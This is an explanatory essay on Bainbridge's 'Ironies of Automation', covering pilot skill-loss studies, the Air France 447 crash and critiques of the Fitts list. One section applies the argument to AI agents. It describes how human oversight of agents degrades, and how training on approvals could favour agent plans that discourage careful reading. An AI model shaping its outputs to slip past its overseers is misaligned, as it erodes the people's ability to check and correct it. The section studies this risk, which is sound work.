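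If a process is simple and cheap to stop, it can shut down automatically and the operator does not have to take over. But an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and some plants are too complex or costly to shut down at every fault. In these cases, the right response depends on how quickly a failure develops. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge wrote, the plant should not be built. For failures that develop at intermediate speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced until they are automatic, provided that the designers have foreseen every category of failure.

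Bainbridge suggested that operators could keep up their manual skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, in which case the plant had to provide simulator practice. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of the process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic, expensive one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies and giving trainees unfamiliar problems to solve. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to provide the intelligence.

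A computer could also make its decisions by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, so that an operator who disagreed could trace the steps back to the point of disagreement. This is Bainbridge's most direct answer to the impossible task of monitoring the computer, but it sacrifices some of the speed and efficiency that justified using one. A plant that competes on cost therefore has a reason not to do it.

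Some people had suggested adding artificial signals to keep operators alert while they monitored the system. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

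Operators get plenty of practice in their normal work when alarms are frequent, but when alarms are rare, someone has to pay for that practice as training. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony about training, that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in it. That investment is also the hardest to defend in a budget, since operators may go years without using what they learned.

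### Computers that help the operator decide

In the rest of the paper, Bainbridge turned from people backing up computers to computers helping people who remain in control. She expected people to stay involved because some functions cost more to automate than the product is worth, and because the public might refuse to accept a dangerous system with nobody in it. These reasons could keep people involved even after machines outperform them, but neither would make those people good at the job.

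A computer that gives instructions can leave the operator as a mere link between it and the controls, as SAGE's operators were when they read the computer's figures to pilots. Bainbridge remarked that the computer might as well operate a more reliable device directly. Even when the computer only gives advice, people who follow it react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. An operator who can take in everything at a glance from a very good display may also learn less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning.

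A computer can also take over some of the work when the operator is busy. In one set of experiments, people with a single quantity to control did better by hand, but in a simulated cockpit, where they had much more to attend to, an autopilot improved their results. Help therefore seems most useful under heavy load. However, Sinaiko, who had run the Cornfield air defense experiments, observed that operators let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, apparently because they trusted it less then.

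### What the 1951 group had already seen

Fitts and colleagues had made several of these points 32 years earlier.

| Point | The 1951 report | Bainbridge in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle monitors miss things | Yes, from Mackworth's experiments | Yes, from the same experiments |
| Taking over requires knowledge of the recent situation | Yes | Yes, with an account of what operators keep in mind |
| Manual skill fades | A brief warning about pilots | An explanation of what fades and how it affects control |
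| New staff may never learn the job | One case, of assistants at new flight boards | A general worry about the next generation |
| Operators inherit an arbitrary set of tasks | No | Yes |
| People cannot check a machine that decides better | No | Yes |
| Reliable systems may need the most training | Only that training for emergencies would become harder | Yes |

Bainbridge's most important addition is the point about checking. The 1951 group thought people were bad monitors because their attention lapses, which better displays or livelier work might partly correct. Bainbridge's argument would hold even for a monitor whose attention never lapsed. She also argued that the problems are connected, because each improvement in the machine leaves the person who is supposed to back it up less able to do so.

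The 1951 group proposed the bolder remedy of having machines monitor people. Bainbridge mentioned interlocks and other automatic checks on human error, but most of her remedies support an operator who still monitors the machine.

Bainbridge does not cite the 1951 report, and she seems to have known the Fitts list through later versions. Graceful degradation, which she took from such lists, is not one of the original eleven statements. She agreed with other writers that giving people and machines the tasks each does best was no longer enough, because this approach left out how they work together and how operators keep their skill and motivation. The 1951 group had brought up skill and motivation, though not in the list itself.

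### How strong her evidence was

Bainbridge reported no new experiment, and the support for her claims is uneven. For the loss of manual skill, she cited comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators. These show the value of skill, but they did not include operators who had stopped practicing. She gave no figure for how fast skill fades, which researchers later measured in pilots. She also overstated the result on vigilance, since Mackworth's observers got worse after half an hour but still caught most of the signals. The study of the unhelpful computer aid was presented as a symposium talk, and the story about the night shift comes from a single plant.

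One of her sources gives a less gloomy picture of the operator's job. In a preliminary survey, operators reported less stress and better health where the process was highly controllable, whether by hand or with adequate automatic equipment. Poor automation may have been more of a problem for them than automation itself.

Bainbridge claimed only that automation may expand the problems with the operator. She did not compare accidents in automated and manual plants, so she could not show whether automation makes a plant more dangerous overall. Automation can make a plant safer even if its operators become worse at handling its failures. Her argument about checking needs no survey or experiment, because it follows from the reason for installing the computer.

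### Looking back after thirty years

Bainbridge's paper became far better known than most of the work it drew on. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for the best-known earlier paper on cockpit automation.

In *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for Bainbridge's ironies in fields that depend heavily on technology. They concluded that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They also described a new irony from cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power on demand. This is so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. Baxter and colleagues relied on published cases, so they could not say how common these problems were.

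Strauch, an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, matched Bainbridge's points to particular accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system. The ship began to wander, so they raised the limit on its steering, which silenced the alarms and made the wandering worse. Then they handed over to the second mate, who didn't know about the settings. When the turns grew sharper, he switched to manual steering and caused larger and larger swings. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over may make the process oscillate and be unable to tell a fault from his own mistakes.

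In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton, Canada, but for more than 17 hours the operators thought they were seeing a harmless gap in the flow. The usual response to a gap is to raise the pressure, so they twice started the pumps and forced more oil out of the break. They called in their supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons escaped, and the cleanup cost over $1 billion. The operators' simulator practice had become routine and did not prepare them for this case.

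Strauch chose these accidents because they closely fit Bainbridge's account. Accident reports also leave out the times when an operator takes over smoothly or an automatic system prevents a mistake. Strauch acknowledged that accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear power had become less frequent, and credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. He still considered the ironies unresolved, because companies have little incentive to train people beyond what regulators require, and designers keep adding functions that operators have no time to master.

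Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applied Bainbridge's argument to the human factors discipline. They think its practitioners treat the variability of human work as a fault and use training, procedures and design to reduce it. Yet systems keep running because people adapt to conditions that designers did not foresee. In one study, anesthesia teams had to relabel and rearrange a new patient monitor's display before every operation to make it usable, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Bainbridge had made a similar point about operators who learn to follow instructions and then have to improvise.

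### Her argument applied to AI

Around the paper's fortieth anniversary, Bainbridge wrote that technology for supporting operators had progressed but that the questions evidently remained. Reinbold (2025), in *Ironies of Agentic AI*, quotes her remark and predicts the same problems for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. Reinbold expects that people will have to step in less often, but in harder cases and with less practice. The proposed remedies, mostly taken from Bainbridge, are training, simulation, periods of manual work and systems that fail obviously.

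Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, is most concerned about the next generation. The people who now check AI systems learned their trade by doing the work, and their successors may not get that chance. Friedrichsen does not expect language models ever to be free of errors, and so sees no easy way to do without the checker. But even a machine that still makes errors can make the checker useless, if the person's corrections do more harm than good, as in the arithmetic above.

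Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of AI agents must approve a stream of requests, and many stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may train a system on its users' approvals, and tired users tend to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training could then favor plans that discourage careful reading, which would make the next round of approvals worse.

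They present this loop as a possibility and ask for more research on how oversight declines in practice, so the evidence does not yet support their slogan. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize.

Among other measures, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge had warned that extra failures would destroy the operator's trust. Her objection should matter less if overseers learn afterward which errors were planted, because they would then know not to count those errors against the agent. But planted errors can test only for mistakes someone has thought of, and Bainbridge made the same complaint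 about simulators.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a "new irony" in which people install AI to catch hazards, but a model told to look for one thing leaves out another that it could otherwise have reported. A person who trusts the model is then poorly placed to notice the omission.

The problem also arises in teaching, where students have not yet learned the skills that automation could erode. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) is a plan for courses in which AI agents do much of the computing. Students first work through a method by hand, then look for errors that the teacher has inserted, and take weekly quizzes to keep the knowledge in use. The plan is presented as a bet that this will be enough practice. It may not be, since pilots' manual skills have declined despite far more training than a short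 phase of working by hand.

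## Pilots and automated cockpits

Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation makes the operator's job harder implies that airline pilots will check a reliable machine less closely, struggle to take over when it fails, and lose skills they no longer use. Researchers have tested all three predictions in simulators, and all three problems occurred together in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

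An airliner has several automatic systems that can work together or separately. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets engine power. A flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make, much as the Zero Reader did around 1950. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs the autopilot from one point to the next. Pilots program these systems, watch them, and switch them off when they want to fly by hand.

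### Watching a machine that usually works

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that it affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. An earlier report from the same group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), seems to describe one of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

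Each person used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level. Meanwhile, a program monitored four gauges, which showed 16 faults every ten minutes. When the program detected a fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it. When it missed one, the light stayed green, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

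For half of the people, the program caught faults at a constant rate, 14 of every 16 for some and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating program were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while people with the constant program continued to detect few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the program off. People who had used the constant program then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than those who had used the alternating one.

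People neglected the gauges only when they had other work to do, so boredom does not explain this result. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. The researchers had also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so they were partly following instructions when they looked at the gauges less. Looking less was also fairly sensible if the program caught 14 of 16 faults. It is harder to defend for a program that missed seven faults every ten minutes, yet people using that program did not detect significantly more of its failures.

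That last comparison had only six people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Even the better program was far less reliable than an autopilot. The experiment shows that people relax when a machine behaves consistently, but it cannot show whether they relax further as the machine improves from 99 percent to 99.9. In an earlier simulation of air traffic monitoring, a computer aid did not make people worse at detecting the problems it missed.

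Complacency can also affect people who rely on a machine to check their work. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on takeoff from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people aboard. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that add lift at low speed. An automatic warning should have alerted them, but it failed, and they had not checked for themselves. The 1951 group had recommended that machines monitor people in this way. Such monitoring presumably catches many more mistakes than it causes, but it gives a crew a reason to check less carefully.

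### Taking over after a failure

A pilot who notices a failure still has to work out what the aircraft is doing. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, a 2022 paper on self-driving cars, reports from research on drivers that they are in the loop when they steer and monitor, on the loop when they only monitor, and out of the loop when they do neither. A pilot whose autopilot is flying should be on the loop, so it matters whether monitoring alone prepares the pilot well enough to take over.

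Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, helped people make decisions. They varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation were slower to decide what to do. According to the paper on self-driving cars, passive monitors still noticed basic information but understood less of what it meant. A pilot in this state could read the airspeed correctly and not realize that it didn't match the angle of the nose. *User Centered Design (VII)*, a 2021 Chinese review of cockpit automation, adds that an intermediate level of automation made up for the awareness that people lost under full automation.

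Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate colored boxes that drifted toward the center of a screen. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The levels differed in whether the student, the computer or both watched the screen, proposed strategies, chose one and carried it out. Students eliminated the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also proposed strategies, perhaps because considering its proposals took time.

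The simulation also switched to manual control without warning for a minute at a time, three times in each of two ten-minute trials. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper on the same kind of task, again with 30 people, reports that having the computer carry out the actions helped only while the computer was working. People recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. But they were more aware of the situation when the computer chose the strategy. Awareness may therefore depend on having time to look around as well as on taking part, which complicates the advice to keep people as active as possible.

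A short absence from the controls may do no harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten minutes of doing three tasks by hand and ten minutes with one of them automated. They showed no significant loss when they took the automated task back, although they had noticed only a quarter to a half of the small errors the automation made. But each group had only six people, and they knew they would resume the task, whereas a pilot who has cruised for three hours may have to take over unexpectedly.

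### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year. Each flew an arrival, an approach to land and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The researchers took away different automatic systems at different times. An experienced copilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not offer advice or point out problems.

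The researchers distinguished hand-eye skill, which consists of scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skill, which includes knowing where the aircraft is, remembering what comes next and recognizing a faulty instrument. They tested navigation by having the pilots use radio beacons on the ground instead of the flight management computer. All 16 had learned to do this in their first training, but none still practiced it.

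| Task without automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival, using basic instruments | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the assigned altitude during arrival, using basic instruments | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Stay above the minimum height for the approach | 3 of 16 pilots |
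| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 pilots |

Only 2 of the 16 pilots ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but most hand-eye skills had held up well. The exception was the busy climb after a missed approach. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The text of the paper attributes the worse result to flying with a flight director, but the table appears to attribute it to flying without one. The table seems more likely to be right, since a flight director does part of the pilot's work.

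Only one pilot navigated without making any of the errors the researchers scored. The others still remembered how to operate the beacon equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and prepare for the next step, tasks the flight management computer normally does for them.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but 5 did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all 5 strayed from their altitude. In the hardest test, a blockage made every airspeed indicator wrong. Fifteen pilots correctly diagnosed the problem, but 15 let the aircraft get slow enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Eight pilots set off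 the stick shaker at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose as they should, but only 5 added power.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and had more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Differences in mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in navigation errors (r² = 0.31).

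Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, but lose them if they daydream. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is a correlation among 16 volunteers, and some pilots may be less attentive in everything they do. The researchers also tested the pilots only once, assumed that the pilots had once been good at these tasks, and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft.

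Better evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues took as their model. The researchers trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Well-learned hand-eye skills survived, while memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Bainbridge had expected the fine control of a process to be especially likely to fade, but this was mostly wrong for pilots who had first learned it thoroughly. Her point that people retain knowledge only by using it fits both studies better.

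### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The crew included three pilots so that they could take turns resting. A little after 2 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit of the Airbus A330. The French air accident bureau, BEA, reconstructed the next few minutes from the aircraft's recorders for its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

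Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. At 2:10:05, the measured speeds no longer agreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, then the autothrottle. The flight controls also changed from what Airbus calls normal law, in which computers keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The crew therefore had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and near storms, with unreliable speed readings and without the usual stall protection.

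| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The copilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose; a stall warning sounds briefly |
| About 10 seconds | The crew notice that they have lost the speed readings |
| About 45 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for almost a minute; the pilot adds power and keeps the nose up |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet; the speed readings have become valid again |
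| About 1 minute 35 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 4 minutes 25 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people aboard died. AeroSafety World (2012), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the fall from 35,000 feet took four and a half minutes. To prevent the stall, however, the crew had to recognize the problem and lower the nose in the first minute. After that, they needed to recover deliberately, putting the nose well down and losing a lot of height.

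When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight with suitable power. The crew could have kept it there by holding the nose angle and power roughly steady until the ice cleared. BEA listed the inconsistent airspeeds as the first cause, followed by "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The crew knew that the speeds were wrong and the control law had changed. They never said aloud that the aircraft had stalled, although the stall warning sounded for long periods.

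The accident strongly supports the claim about takeover. The crew had to take over in a confusing situation, and within a minute they had turned a temporary loss of information into a stall. The accident gives little support to the claim about complacency, because the disconnection alerted the crew to the failure at once.

The evidence about skill is less clear. BEA found that the copilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that altitude, so they may never have learned the skill, rather than lost it through disuse. Bainbridge had warned that this could happen to the generation after the manual operators. The simulator pilots tested by Casner and colleagues were much more experienced, and nearly all also came close to a stall when their airspeed readings failed. But most lowered the nose at the first warning, while the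 copilot of Flight 447 generally kept pulling back.

Crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings to ice at high altitude and kept control, so having to take over abruptly does not by itself explain the crash. Airbus and Air France already knew that this model of airspeed probe could ice up, and the airline was beginning to replace it. Several features of the aircraft made it harder to recover. At times the flight director reappeared and displayed commands to raise the nose. The two pilots' control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings from the angle sensors and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could then bring the warning back.

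Flying magazine's *The Final Chapter* concludes from BEA's findings that almost all the causes were associated with crew training and expectations. Training was certainly important, but this conclusion gives the equipment too little weight. A warning that stops as the stall gets worse would mislead a well-trained crew too. The captain also left without making clear which copilot was in charge, a problem unrelated to automation.

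### Gains in routine work and losses in failures

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to examine whether automation generally makes failures worse, which a single accident cannot show. According to the Chinese review of cockpit automation, their meta-analysis found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at manual work. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Awareness and manual performance were most likely to suffer when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing the action.

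Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the generality of this trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room and did not find it. Unlike most laboratory participants, professional crews have years of training, work in teams and use procedures for recovering from faults, which could affect the results. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

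The dispute is unresolved and is mainly about how far the laboratory results extend to trained crews. The pilots in the 747 simulator were also professionals, and they had trouble with unfamiliar faults. However, their copilot was not allowed to help, which removed a protection that real crews have. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is a good reason not to assume that a loss measured in the laboratory would be the same size in an airline.

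However much skill pilots lose, automation can make flying safer overall if it prevents enough dangerous situations. Suppose that without automation, such situations arise on 100 of every million flights and crews fail to recover from 2 percent of them, resulting in two accidents. If automation reduces the dangerous situations to 5 but makes crews five times as likely to fail in each, there will be 0.5 accidents per million flights, a quarter as many as before.

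The historical record is at least consistent with a gain of this kind. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight was about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 during the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits.

As cockpits were automated, engines also became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, and airlines taught crews to question one another's decisions. Some of the most valuable devices leave the flying to the pilots. Ground proximity systems warn them when they are about to fly into terrain, and collision avoidance systems give instructions to climb or descend away from another aircraft. The accident record therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the autopilot, though it does rule out the idea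 that automation has made airline flying more dangerous on balance.

### Practice by hand

Aviation regulators have responded mainly by asking for more practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice. The FAA's 2022 guidance on managing the flight path advises airlines to maintain pilots' manual flying skills both in training and in regular service. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly with unreliable airspeed, two of the problems the crew of Flight 447 faced.

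The results from the 747 simulator suggest that pilots need more practice than disconnecting the autopilot provides. A pilot who follows the flight director by hand practices moving the controls, but a computer still decides which movements to make. Casner and colleagues doubted that this would maintain instrument scanning skills, and they recommended separate practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults. Practice also has to include surprises. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced puzzling instrument faults at their airline did no better than other pilots on the three faults in the experiment, possibly because airlines tend to repeat a few familiar ones.

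Pilots also need to know when to use less automation. According to the Chinese review, most training covers the basic operation of the systems but gives little help with choosing among them. A late change to the landing instructions can lead a crew to reprogram the flight management computer when they are busiest, although flying the new path with less automation might be easier. In a survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 countries, the share who thought pilots should avoid reprogramming under heavy workload ranged from 35 to 64 percent by country. Opinion varied more between countries than between airlines in the same country, so a recommendation written for one airline may work differently at another.

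### From two pilots to one

Airliners on long routes in the 1950s could carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment took over the work of all three, and by the 1980s manufacturers were designing large airliners for two pilots. Some manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Flying the whole trip with a single pilot would be a further step.

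A study of both arrangements commissioned by EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. It identified problems including pilot incapacitation, fatigue, and the loss of a second person to check decisions. EASA then turned to studying how more advanced cockpits could support the existing two-pilot crew. US rules still require at least two pilots on airline flights.

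Flight 447 shows why cruise is harder to staff than its low workload suggests. The captain took about a minute and a half to return to the cockpit, and by then the aircraft had stalled. A sleeping pilot would probably take longer, and until then a lone pilot would have to fly the aircraft, diagnose the fault and notice any mistakes without help. A second pilot does not guarantee safety, since Flight 447 had two copilots in the cockpit. But a cockpit designed for one pilot would need automation that keeps flying safely through failures like a blocked probe, because it could no longer rely on a crew to take over.

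## Objections to the Fitts list, and how its eleven statements have aged

The 747 pilots in the simulator had all once learned to navigate by radio beacon, but most made errors at it after years of leaving the work to a computer. A designer who compared pilots with the computer when it was new could have reached a different conclusion from one who compared them later. Some critics object to the Fitts list mainly because of this kind of change. Others doubt that designers can compare people with machines at all, or that a list of comparisons helps anyone build a real system.

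### Whether people and machines are comparable

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the list but rejected the comparison between people and machines. As de Winter and Dodou present his argument, together with later versions, it is roughly that an engineer who compares a person with a machine describes the person's function in machine terms. Once a function is described that way, engineers can build a machine that performs it more efficiently than a person. The comparison therefore always favors the machine, and where a person is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". He thought of people and machines as complementary. In 1987 James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, put the argument as a paradox, saying that a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and that only human flexibility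 can cope with the rest. Fitts had made much the same point in 1962.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 group knew some human abilities resist mechanical description. As support, they cite the report's foreword, which quotes a warning against relying only on a "machine" model of human behavior. But that warning is about psychologists' theories. It doesn't rule out a machine with any particular ability, so it doesn't refute Jordan's argument.

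A better answer is that an engineer can compare two performances without describing how either party produces them. Measuring how far a pilot and an autopilot stray from the runway's centerline requires no theory of how the pilot thinks. Reason's paradox has a related weakness, because engineers no longer need an exact description of a task to automate it. In machine learning, they give a program examples from which it derives its own rule. Nobody has written down how people recognize faces, yet de Winter and Dodou cite work from 2009 in which computers outperformed people at this task under certain conditions. Jordan may have been right that comparison favors the machine, but he seems to have been wrong about why. A comparison needs a score, and engineers can often use the same score to train a machine.

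Jordan's alternative is also hard to tell apart from the list. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but completely inflexible. This is itself a comparison, and de Winter and Dodou count it as one of only two simpler versions of the Fitts list they could find. A difference in kind also doesn't guarantee that a person and a machine are complementary, meaning that they do better together than either does alone. A flexible person who keeps interrupting a consistent machine may make the result worse.

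In 2002 Robert Hoffman and colleagues drew up an "Un-Fitts list". It pairs each limitation of machines with something people have to do about it, rather than saying who is better at what. For example, machines have little sensitivity to context, so people have to keep them aligned with it. Other rows pair human strengths with the help people still want from machines. This gives designers a description of the work that connects people and machines, which the 1951 list lacks. But the rows about machines still record what the machines of the day did badly, so they go out of date for the same reason as the original.

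### Whether a machine can simply take a person's place

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) object to every method based on deciding "who does what", because automation also changes people's skills and routines. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over one function without causing such changes.

The cockpit experiments support Dekker and Woods's premise, but it is less clear that the premise refutes allocation by comparison. Suppose a pilot performs some function correctly 95 percent of the time and a new machine does so 99 percent of the time. A designer gives the function to the machine and expects the pilot to take over when it fails. If the pilot still succeeds in 95 percent of those cases, the designer can forecast that both will fail in 5 of every 10,000 cases. If lack of practice has cut the pilot's success rate to 70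 percent, both will fail in 30. The forecast was wrong by a factor of six, as Dekker and Woods would expect. Yet a pilot working alone would have failed in 500 cases, so the machine was still the right choice. The error would do more harm if the designer had also used the forecast to decide how much training the pilot needed.

De Winter and Dodou call the charge of substitution false because distinctively human abilities are central to the list. Their reply misses Dekker and Woods's concern about what happens to those abilities after the machine arrives. The 1951 group did discuss lost skill and lost awareness elsewhere in the report, so Dekker and Woods's objection is stronger against the list that engineers copied than against the group that wrote it.

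### Whether designers can use a list

In 1993, Robert Fuld drew on his experience to criticize formal function allocation as a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design. Major textbooks were still recommending it. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, recall that his criticism appeared in the first issue of the magazine *Ergonomics in Design*. It didn't surprise them, but the lack of any response worried them because it suggested that the profession agreed with Fuld.

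Silence is weak evidence of agreement, because people also ignore articles they think are wrong. But others had reached similar conclusions from more evidence. A 1983 report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called the allocation of control functions "an intractable problem" that grows worse as systems become more complex. Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, describe a NATO study group that reviewed the human engineering techniques in use in different countries between 1988 and 1991. The group judged function allocation the weakest class of technique. It then organized a workshop to improve function allocation, but the workshop found no new techniques and concluded that the approach had not changed significantly in three decades. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress.

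According to the NATO group, part of the problem was that most techniques only rank humans and machines against each other, so few analyses could give any indication of how well the whole system would perform. Suppose a designer can automate only one of two functions, and machines are better at both. Automation would prevent half of all errors in one function and one in a hundred in the other. A list would favor machines for both without showing this difference.

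Hancock and Scallen's more basic objection is that the allocation problem is "chronically underspecified", meaning that no one at any point in a design knows enough about the situation to describe every task in the list's terms. Reading an altimeter in calm cruise and reading it while three alarms sound count as the same function, but a pilot may do one well and the other badly. The objection is correct, though it applies to much of engineering, and engineers usually respond by testing. Beevis and Essens report that the workshop wanted designers to test an allocation as early as possible with simulations and rapid prototypes.

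Hancock and Scallen's remedy was dynamic allocation. In *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation* (2001), Scallen and Hancock contrast it with the traditional method of fixing the division during design. A critic whose comment appears in Hancock and Scallen's *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (1997) agreed that dynamic allocation was far superior for complex systems but complained that they had not said who would trigger the changes. Having to trigger a change gives the person one more thing to do at the busiest moment, but a change triggered by the computer may surprise them.

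*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review by NRC staff, covers 123 works, mainly from after 1983. In all 111 works that discussed keeping people in the loop, the researchers favored dynamic over fixed allocation, and most wanted people to control the switching. The review also describes an assembly method in which an algorithm initially divides the tasks. If the human assembler then slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more of the work until the assembler's performance improves.

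The agreement is probably this complete partly because many researchers who write about the subject are proposing a new allocation method, and they seldom argue for leaving the allocation unchanged. Dynamic allocation also keeps the list's basic idea. The assembly method still compares what the person and the robot can do, but it repeats the comparison during the work and uses measurements where the 1951 group had to use general statements.

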